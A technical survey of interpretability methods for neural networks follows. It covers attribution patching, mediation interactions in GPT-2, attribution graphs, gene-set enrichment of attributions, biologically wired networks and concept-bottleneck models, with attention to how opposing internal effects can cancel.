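Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching is a much faster approximation that multiplies the difference between a unit's two activations by the slope of the output with respect to that unit. It estimates the effect of patching every unit from two forward runs and one backward run.

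These estimates can be far too small when a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. An analyst who tests only the top-ranked units will probably never test this one.

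The correction that Kramár and colleagues propose, GradDrop, blocks the slopes from passing through one layer at a time and repeats the estimate. It then averages the absolute values, scaling the result slightly because blocking a unit's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the network has 12 layers and the indirect route in the example passes through just one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves 0.01. The corrected estimate is

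$$\frac{1.00 + 10 \times 0.01}{11} = 0.10.$$

This matches the true total only by coincidence, but the unit now ranks high enough for an analyst to test it by real patching.

Kramár and colleagues tried GradDrop on a 12-billion-parameter language model. They highlight three neurons that GradDrop recovered from among those the fast method had missed most badly. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

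GradDrop reports only a magnitude, so it helps analysts find units with opposing routes, but they still need path patching to separate the routes. It helps less when analysts average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on which prompts are paired. Kramár and colleagues say that even the corrected method can miss important units, and they add a statistical test to bound how large the missed effects could be.

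### Interaction between components

Exact patching is also ambiguous because it can run in two directions. The steps above put an activation from the comparison input into the run on the case, but an analyst could instead put an activation from the case into the run on the comparison input. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two directions measure different effects. The reverse direction gives Pearl's indirect effect, and the usual direction gives Kenny's version, where the cause already has its new value.

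If M is the component's activation, the usual effect equals the reverse effect plus an interaction term:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(x, M_x) - Y(x^*, M_x) - Y(x, M_{x^*}) + Y(x^*, M_{x^*}).$$

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In Pearl's example of a drug that works only with aspirin, the usual effect is 1, the reverse effect is 0 and the interaction is 1.

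The interaction term does not measure cancellation, so an analyst who finds no interaction still has to check for opposing routes. In the network with units u and v, the two routes from u are +0.40 and −0.38, but both directions give 0.02 for u and the interaction is zero.

To see how much interactions matter in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both kinds of effect and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed by one word. On the names task, it was 0.919 when the comparison prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15.

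The size of the interaction depends on how much changing the input changes the component, how much it changes the rest of the model, and how curved the later computation is. Many artificial test networks are too simple to show the interaction. It was essentially absent in 99 of 129 small networks that researchers compiled from known programs, so a method could do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a real language model.

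The table shows the results for five heads on the names task, with unrelated names for comparison. Positive numbers favour the right name.

| Head | Role | Reverse effect | Interaction | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Copies the right name | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
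| 10.7 | Suppresses copied names | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
| 11.10 | Suppresses copied names | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 |

Head 9.6 hurts when measured by the usual effect but helps when measured by the reverse effect, probably because other heads in the intact model more than make up for its loss. Ranking by the usual effect would put it near the bottom of the 144 heads, although it is one of the three main heads that copy the right name. Ranking by the reverse effect would make head 5.5 look almost irrelevant, because that head helps only when later heads can use its information.

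Vaidvanathan and colleagues also argue that interaction explains why patching misses backup heads. The evidence for this is mixed. Four backup heads that behave like Name Mover Heads do rank much lower by the usual effect, and all four have negative interactions. But disabling the Name Mover Heads barely changed the effects of three of them, so their negative interactions do not come from backing up those heads. Head 10.2 had a small interaction of −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Mover Heads were disabled. A head's interaction with the whole model doesn't identify which other heads it backs up, so finding them requires patching heads together.

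Joint patching can also reverse the sign of a group's effect. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Disabling the other 118 heads lowered the score difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they were supporting the correct name. When the circuit was already disabled, disabling these heads raised the difference by 1.08, so they were supporting the wrong name. The effect of head 10.7 also changed sign, from −1.25 to +0.27, when the Name Mover Heads were disabled. An explanation that lists a component as opposing the answer therefore has to specify the state of the rest of the model.

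### Attribution graphs

Patching whole attention heads is coarse, and single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic, an AI company, developed to trace routes between more readable parts. It has four steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process information at each position in the text. The replacement has far more units than the original, but only a few are active at once, and many of them respond to a recognizable concept. The paper calls them features, although they are not inputs.
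2. Run the replacement on one prompt. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each head looks, and add correction terms so that the output matches the original model exactly.
3. Draw an arrow from each active unit to each later unit that it affects.
4. Remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output.

The arrow from unit s to unit t has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

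where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A positive weight means that s pushes t up, and a negative weight means that s holds it down. The arrows into a unit add up to its total input, so the graph shows a +3 and a −2 separately if they arrive from different units.

In a companion study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found a group of units that is active by default and promotes the response "I don't know". Units that respond to familiar names inhibit this group, which allows the model to answer. The researchers suspect that the model often invents facts when this inhibition happens by mistake. An attribution score could show that a familiar name made an answer more likely, but not that it did so by turning off a refusal.

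Suppression is still hard to see in these graphs because they contain only active units. A fully suppressed unit disappears, along with the arrows showing what suppressed it. An analyst would need a second graph, for an unfamiliar name, to see what the familiar name had turned off. According to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of research notes, the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts.

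The graphs also leave out much of the computation:

- Without the correction terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The correction terms close this gap, but they appear in the graph as error nodes with no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't explain where they come from.
- Removing weak parts makes the graph about ten times smaller, but reduces the share of behaviour it explains by 20%.
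- Freezing the attention patterns means that the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it.

In the names task, Wang and colleagues found heads that help the model choose the right name by stopping the Name Mover Heads from attending to the wrong one. This route works entirely by changing attention, so an attribution graph would leave it out because its attention patterns are frozen.

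A single arrow can also hide opposing effects. Ameisen and colleagues define a connection's strength as a sum over all the linear paths between two units, including paths through different attention heads. If a Name Mover Head and a negative head both carry information from "Mary" to the output, the graph combines their contributions into one arrow. The analyst would have to split the arrow by head to see that they oppose each other.

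The replacement model could produce the same output as the original model by a different mechanism, so researchers check the graphs by changing units in the original and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. The results generally agree with the predictions in direction, with some exceptions.

Work in 2026 has mostly extended the method to new settings. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process both images and text, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) uses it to trace how a model comes to represent a concept. Both still freeze the attention patterns. *ADAG* (2026) traces the model's own neurons, which avoids the errors of a trained replacement. It also automatically groups the neurons and describes each group in words.

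*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) draws graphs of what changed between a base model and a version trained to reason. The arrows also include indirect effects through the base model's MLPs. This keeps the graph focused on the changes, but it creates another way for opposing effects to cancel within a single arrow.

### Explanations that change the route

Interventions can also show whether the inputs an explanation highlights lead to the prediction through the same internal route as the original input. The insertion test, a common test of image explanations, starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order of their attribution scores, and records the probability of the predicted class at each step. A high average probability suggests that the explanation found the pixels that matter. But *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that a partly blank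 image can produce the same prediction through internal channels that the model did not rely on for the original image, which it calls pathway rerouting.

To demonstrate it, they built a method that searches directly for the ranking of pixels with the highest insertion score. They then measured whether this score depended on the original route:

1. Run the network on the original image. In a late layer, remove the channel whose loss lowers the probability of the predicted class most.
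2. Keep removing channels in this way until the probability is less than half its original value.
3. Repeat the insertion test with all of these channels removed.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one. A ratio near 1 means that the explanation hardly needs the channels that supported the original prediction.

The ratio was about 0.79 to 0.82. The same removal had cut the prediction for the original image by more than half, so most of the insertion score came from somewhere else.

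A high ratio alone does not prove rerouting, because the remaining channels might also have supported the original prediction, just as the backup heads in GPT-2 support copying names. Zhang and McMillan therefore also compared the network's activations on the altered and original images, and found large differences. Their search could even make the network predict the target class from an entirely black image.

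A proposed correction called ClipGrad limits the search by blocking the part of any step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. A looser version blocks only steps that would activate units inactive on the original image. With either version, the insertion score again depended on the original channels, and the highlighted regions became more coherent. The strict version preserved the original route best, while the looser one kept more of the gain in insertion score.

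The channel-removal test is stronger evidence for ClipGrad than the activation comparison, because ClipGrad is designed to keep activations similar and should do well on that comparison. However, the removal test covers only channels that support the prediction, so an explanation could pass it and still miss channels that push against the prediction.

SHAP and LIME also run models on altered inputs, which a model could process through different internal routes than the original input. Neither method searches for inputs that produce a high output, which probably makes severe rerouting less likely. But their scores can't show whether rerouting happened.

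### What the methods need

All of these methods require access to the model's internal activations, and patching also requires changing them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers save, replace and remove activations in models such as GPT-2. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces software that draws attribution graphs for popular models with publicly available weights. A patient or loan applicant who can only send inputs to a company's model can't use either tool on it.

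Patching also requires a suitable comparison input, because a component that has the same activation on both inputs gets an effect of zero however important it is. In the names task, comparing with unrelated names made head 5.5 the second most important head by the usual effect. Swapping the two names instead dropped it out of the top 26, because the swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, which the head helps detect. Mahale describes the same problem in software agents. If a step would always choose the same action, drawing that action again changes nothing, so the measured effect is zero whatever the step's influence.

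A route found for one input may also be absent for another. Network A has opposing routes at x = 1 but none at x = −1, where both units are off. In GPT-2, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the reverse effect across prompts was larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit. Attribution graphs apply even more narrowly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the replacement model is guaranteed to match the original only on the prompt used to build it, because the correction terms are specific to that prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image generators, explains one internal unit at one position and one generation step, not a whole image.

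Analysts can test whether a route generalizes by repeating the interventions on many inputs, including ones that might break it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The heads that normally steer attention away from the wrong name now also attended to the second mention of the right one, which the original circuit analysis did not cover.

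## Tying explanations to pathways named in advance

Interventions on a network's units can reveal opposing routes, but someone still has to work out what each unit means. Another approach starts with names that people already understand. Most of this work is in biology, where public databases describe thousands of pathways, which are processes in the cell such as DNA repair. Each entry lists the genes that take part, and this list is called a gene set. A gene set shows which genes are involved in a process, but it doesn't show the route by which a change in one gene would affect an outcome such as a patient's survival.

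Researchers can attach these names to attribution scores after training a model, or build them into the model from the start.

### Gene sets at the two ends of a SHAP ranking

*DeepDTF* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attaches pathway names to its explanations afterwards. Its neural network predicts whether a cancer drug will work on a cell line, a population of cancer cells grown in the laboratory. The inputs are the drug's structure and measurements of the cells, including gene activity, mutations and protein levels. The data cover 256 drugs and 782 cell lines. On cell lines held out of training, the network distinguished sensitive from resistant cases with an AUROC of 0.987.

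The explanation has four steps:

1. Compute a signed SHAP score for each gene, where a positive score means that the gene raised the predicted sensitivity to the drug.
2. Combine the scores across many drugs within each type of cancer.
3. Rank the genes from the most positive score to the most negative.
4. Test whether the members of each known gene set cluster at one end of the ranking.

The fourth step is gene-set enrichment analysis (GSEA). It goes down the ranking, keeping a running total that rises at each gene in the set and falls at every other gene. The enrichment score is the value of this total where it is furthest from zero, and GSEA compares it with the scores expected by chance.

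At the sensitivity end, Zhao and colleagues found gene sets for inflammatory signalling (TNF-alpha through NF-κB), Wnt/beta-catenin signalling and the p53 pathway. At the resistance end, they found gene sets for DNA repair, mTORC1 signalling and the response to interferon gamma. They conclude that the model's predictions rest on coherent biology rather than noise, and they suggest using the results to choose follow-up experiments.

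The results show that the model's scores line up with known groups of genes, which is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses. But they do not show one variable acting through opposing pathways. DNA repair and p53 signalling involve mostly different genes that push the prediction in different directions, and any signed attribution can show that. A single gene that raised sensitivity by one route and lowered it by another would get a score near zero and rank in the middle.

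The word "sensitivity" is also easy to misread. SHAP scores are relative to a baseline, so a gene whose activity lowers predicted sensitivity can still get a positive score, and rank among the sensitivity genes, in a cancer where it is less active than average. A negative score can also belong to a suppressor variable, here a gene that only corrects the reading of another gene.

Effects can also cancel in steps 2 and 4. If the analyst averages over drugs, a gene that raises sensitivity to one drug and lowers it equally for another has an average effect of zero. GSEA then reduces each gene set to one number. In its simplest version, with a ranking of 12 genes and a set of four, each member of the set adds 1/4 to a running total and each of the other eight genes subtracts 1/8. With all four members at the top, the enrichment score is 1. With three at the top and one at the bottom, it is 0.75,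 and a reader can't tell from the score that one gene pushes the other way. With two at each end, the total rises to 0.5 and then falls to −0.5, so the sign of the score is arbitrary.

A second example shows that an overlap can leave the direction of a gene's effect unknown. *Predicting Therapeutic Outcome via Aligning Patient-Specific Knowledge Graph and Gene-Level Perturbation Representations* (2026) tests the top-ranked genes from a model of the response to paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug. These genes include 64 of the 241 that paclitaxel makes more active and 62 of the 249 that it makes less active, and both overlaps are statistically significant. The model seems to rely on genes that react to the drug, but the overlaps don't show whether any of these genes helps or hinders the treatment.

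### Enrichment without training

GSEA's comparison with chance shows that a gene set's position in the ranking is probably not an accident, but not that the position comes from anything the model learned. In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy (2026) tested this with a network that identifies 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes with 93.1% accuracy.

The scores came from gradient × input, which multiplies the slope of the output with respect to each gene by that gene's activity. In a linear model, this equals the marginal SHAP score against a baseline of zero. The top genes included well-known markers of particular tissues, and the rankings had 54 significant associations with gene sets that record how cells respond to disturbances, compared with an average of 14.9 for random gene sets with matching levels of activity.

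Untrained networks also produced significant associations that fitted the tumour's tissue, and so did ranking genes by their average activity, which uses no model. The associations alone therefore don't show that the network had learned biology. Untrained networks probably produced them because gradient × input multiplies each slope by the gene's activity. Different tissues have different active genes, so even random slopes give scores that carry information about the tissue. Slopes alone gave no associations.

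A different test did separate the trained network from these controls. Grundy replaced the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how far the network's classification margin fell:

| Source of the ranking | Fall in the margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average gene activity | 17.1 |
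| Slopes alone | less than 1 |
| Random genes with matching activity | less than 1 |

The trained rankings were clearly better at finding genes that the classifier depends on, but the untrained ranking still produced a fall about 70% as large. The test also replaces ten genes together and records only the total effect, so it can't distinguish the routes from any one gene to the prediction.

Grundy concludes that enrichment alone can't establish that an explanation reflects the classifier, and that the gene sets mostly described the tissue rather than the cancer. The lists of marker genes also changed a lot when Grundy altered the network's configuration or its random starting point. Their average overlap, measured as shared genes divided by the distinct genes across both lists, was 0.20 and 0.23. Two lists of ten genes with that much overlap would share three or four.

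These findings show that DeepDTF's explanation lacks two controls, since Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network and no test of replacing the top genes. The findings don't refute DeepDTF, which uses a different model, scores and gene sets. SHAP subtracts a baseline, which should remove some of the influence of gene activity, but scores combined within one cancer type could still reflect which genes are unusually active in that tissue.

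Some attributions do pass a control of this kind. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studies models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes after a disturbance. As training went on, attributions recovered more of the genes known to respond. Early in training, they already beat untrained networks, although the model's predictions did not yet.

The absence of a gene set from the results is also hard to interpret. When a model relies on one gene from a correlated group, a pathway that matters might contribute only that gene to the top of the ranking, which is not enough for GSEA to detect the pathway. *LaCoGSEA* (2026) goes further, arguing that attribution methods pick out the few genes sufficient for a prediction, while biological pathways involve many genes that carry overlapping information. That is too strong for SHAP, which does not look for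 a small set of features.

### Networks wired like the database

The second approach gives the model named parts before training. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers on networks whose hidden units stand for genes or biological pathways. A gene's unit connects to a pathway's unit only if a database lists the gene as a member of that pathway, and pathway units connect to units for broader processes. *Biology-informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* traces much of the field to DCell, a network of this kind that uses yeast cells' genes to predict how fast they grow.

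Such wiring could make opposing routes visible. In network A, one unit raises the output by 3 and another lowers it by 2. If the first unit were labeled "cell growth" and the second "cell death", an analyst who measured their contributions could tell which process raised the output and which lowered it, and not just that x scored 1.

The labels come from the database, though, and training adjusts the units only to make the final prediction accurate. The wiring limits which genes can feed into the unit called "cell growth", but nothing requires that unit to track cell growth.

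In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether the biological connections in these models matter. They found 20 published models that use pathway information and could run 15 of them. The models predict outcomes such as cancer survival, cancer recurrence, drug sensitivity and Alzheimer's disease from gene activity, mutations or protein levels. For each model, the researchers built a version with random connections in place of the biological ones, keeping the number of connections per unit the same. For models that arrange their data as graphs or images, they randomized the arrangement instead. They then trained and tested each version 20 times.

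The random version did significantly better in three of the 15 models, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. The table gives average scores for six of the models, with the three significant results first. Higher is better for every measure.

| Model | Task | Measure | Biological wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
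| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathGNN | Long-term survival | AUROC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| P-NET | Cancer state | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |

Caranzano and colleagues attribute the benefit of pathway wiring to its sparsity. A network with few connections has less freedom to fit noise, which helps when there are many genes and few patients. They repeated the randomization 30 times for five of the models, which ruled out the possibility that a single random network had done well by chance. Where the original papers gave no training settings, they tuned the settings for the biological version and reused them for the random one, which should have favoured the biological version. They could still have missed a small advantage for the biological version, because scores for some models varied a lot between runs.

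The random versions also found many of the same important genes. In DeepKEGG, 21 of the top 100 features matched known tumour genes when the wiring was biological, and 20 did when it was random. In PINNet, SHAP gave higher importance to known Alzheimer's genes under both kinds of wiring. A network whose "DNA repair" unit received random genes would probably still predict accurately and produce a sensible list of genes, so neither result is evidence that a unit with that label computes anything about DNA repair.

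The gene comparisons covered only inputs, so they do not prove that the units in biologically wired networks are meaningless. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) examined the units of P-NET, which predicts whether prostate cancer has spread and has 9,229 gene units and 3,073 pathway units. P-NET scores each unit's importance with DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the layers.

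P-NET's accuracy stayed about the same when it was retrained 50 times from different random starting points. Many units kept similar importance scores, but a substantial number did not, and in two layers the top unit of the published network usually ranked only second. In another model, DTox, the correlation between the scores of two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so a ranking reported from one run could be almost exactly reversed in the next.

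Esser-Skala and Fortelny ran two control experiments to see how much P-NET's wiring contributes to its units' importance scores. In the first, they gave the network artificial data in which every input predicted the outcome perfectly, so any difference in scores between units had to come from the wiring. In the second, they shuffled the outcomes among patients, which left nothing real to learn. Some units got high scores in both experiments, and did so consistently when the network was retrained. Units that receive information from many others tend to get high scores regardless of the data.

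To correct for this, they subtract the score a unit gets with shuffled outcomes from the score it gets with real ones. The gene AR, which is central to prostate cancer, still scored high after this correction, while the score of TP53, a gene with many connections, became negative. Correlations between the importance scores for four cancers fell from between 0.55 and 0.83 to between −0.02 and 0.47. They take this as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, which is plausible, but subtracting a noisy background would also lower the correlations. TP53's negative score means that its importance was lower with real outcomes than with shuffled ones, not that the gene lowers the risk.

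*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* describes a way to stabilize the scores by switching off random hidden units at each training step. This forces the network to spread its weights across redundant units, whose weights then agreed almost perfectly between training runs. This agreement makes the explanation reproducible but doesn't show that the cell uses both processes.

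The best evidence for biological wiring comes from a different kind of network. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (2026), Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues used a model of signalling inside cells in which each connection stands for a known interaction between two molecules. They added 100 random false connections to the network and trained it, and did this for 50 models in each of nine settings. In seven settings, the false connections ended up with smaller weights than the real ones. Real connections with more support in the literature also tended to have larger weights.

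Both exceptions occurred in one dataset of immune cells when the model was trained with weaker penalties on large weights, and one of those settings gave the best predictions for that dataset. An analyst who chose the most accurate model would have chosen one that did not favour real connections. Nordenstorm and colleagues treat the result as evidence about the network as a whole, not any single connection. The result is compatible with the findings of Caranzano and colleagues, because a network can favour real connections when it has them and still predict no better than one with random wiring.

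### Neural additive models

Other interpretable designs don't need a database. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

An analyst can plot each $f_i$ as a curve that shows exactly what the model does with that feature. This requires no sampling, and unlike LIME's straight line, the curve doesn't depend on a kernel width.

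Each feature still has only one net curve. Network A is a neural additive model with one feature. Its curve for positive x is x, and the +3 and −2 are hidden inside the small network. In the running example, the curves are the same in all three causal worlds. Neural additive models also can't represent effects that change sign with context unless the designer adds terms for pairs of features. For example, if the four input combinations are equally common, the best additive fit to the "exactly one is on" model is a constant 0.5.

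Additive models can suggest opposing effects that aren't there. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, then $5x_1 - 4x_2$ makes the same predictions as $x_1$ alone, but its curves slope steeply in opposite directions. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, warn more generally that a separate term for each contribution does not guarantee a meaningful attribution. Designers usually add constraints during training to make the terms more stable.

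### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, first turns the input into values for concepts that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those values, usually as a weighted sum. Designers train the first step on examples with concept labels, which pushes each unit to match its name in a way that training a pathway-wired network does not.

Let $c_k(x)$ be the value of concept k for input x, and $w_k$ its weight. When the input changes from $x^*$ to $x$, the output changes by

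$$f(x) - f(x^*) = \sum_k w_k\,\bigl[c_k(x) - c_k(x^*)\bigr].$$

Each term is the part of the change that passes through one concept. Suppose a model predicts thrombosis from data that include birth-control pill use, and its concepts are clotting tendency and chance of pregnancy. Changing the input from no pill to pill raises clotting tendency, which has a weight of 0.4, by 1 and lowers chance of pregnancy, which has a weight of 0.76, by 0.5. The terms are therefore +0.40 and −0.38. A single score for the pill would be their sum, 0.02, but the bottleneck gives a separate, named term for each route.

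This works only under certain conditions:

- The designer must have named the concepts that lie on the routes. If the only concept were "overall risk", its value would already combine the two effects.
- Nothing may bypass the concepts. Many designs add an unnamed channel for information that the concepts miss, and if the effect through pregnancy goes there, the −0.38 has no name.
- Each concept's value must contain only what its name says. In an extreme case, the "clotting" unit could absorb the effect of pregnancy as well, rise by only 0.05 and contribute +0.02, while "pregnancy" contributes nothing.

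Researchers call the failure in the last case concept leakage. The numbers would still add up correctly, and changing the clotting unit would still have the predicted effect on the output, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the leakage. The first stage is also an ordinary network, so opposing routes into a single concept can cancel before they reach it. Finally, the terms describe the model, and concluding that the pill really acts through these two routes requires the same causal assumptions as before.

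### An interpretable language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept bottleneck into a language model with 8 billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. It sits just before the layer that scores possible output tokens. The score of token y, $\ell_y$, is then an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept c and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. The contributions have signs, so an analyst can see that one concept supports a word while another opposes it. The developers can also strengthen or weaken a concept and watch the output change.

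The model learned by restoring hidden tokens in text, so hiding a token gives it a normal input and avoids SHAP's problem with unrealistic inputs.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced accuracy slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. Larger models also sent more of their predictions through the named concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This gap reflects both the interpretable design and the smaller amount of training, so the comparison with and without the module is the better measure of the design's effect, though it does not cover models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

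The labels took more work. No suitable list of concepts existed, so the developers extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained another model to mark them in over a trillion tokens of text. They note that the sum is exact, but that people still have to check that each concept's description fits what the unit encodes, and that the layers before the bottleneck remain as opaque as in other models. If those layers raise a concept by 3 and lower it by 2, the explanation shows only a rise of 1.

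### Building in the explanation or adding it later

Rudin made the best-known case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions in 2018, arguing that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. Madsen and colleagues add that ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to develop parts that match human concepts, so the structure that later methods are meant to find may not exist. They also note that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations, and argue that a fixed list of concepts gives every trained version the same vocabulary.

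The last point is only partly convincing. P-NET and DTox also had fixed vocabularies, and the importance of their units still changed between training runs. Labelled concepts should make a unit's meaning more stable, but the model can still divide its weights differently among correlated concepts.

Loss of accuracy is a weaker objection than it used to be, at least for designs that let some information bypass the named parts. Steerling-8B lost little accuracy, while the purely additive models in Enouen and Liu's comparison lost much more. But opposing effects can go unnoticed in the unnamed part of a flexible design, so developers should report how large that part is for each prediction.

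Practical problems may matter more. Somebody has to choose the concepts before training and pay for the labels, and the explanations will omit any pathway that nobody thought of. Only the developer can make these choices, so the approach doesn't help a patient or loan applicant facing an existing model. A familiar name can also do harm, because readers are likely to trust a unit called "DNA repair" more than one called "unit 417", even if neither has passed a test.

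Building the explanation into the model makes the most sense for opposing pathways when experts already know the likely mediators and can measure them, as with pregnancy in the thrombosis example. The designer can then train the model on labelled mediators, vary the input, and check that each mediator responds as its name implies. When nobody knows the pathways in advance, intervening on an ordinary network is a better way to search for them, and named gene sets are more useful for suggesting experiments than for explaining a prediction.
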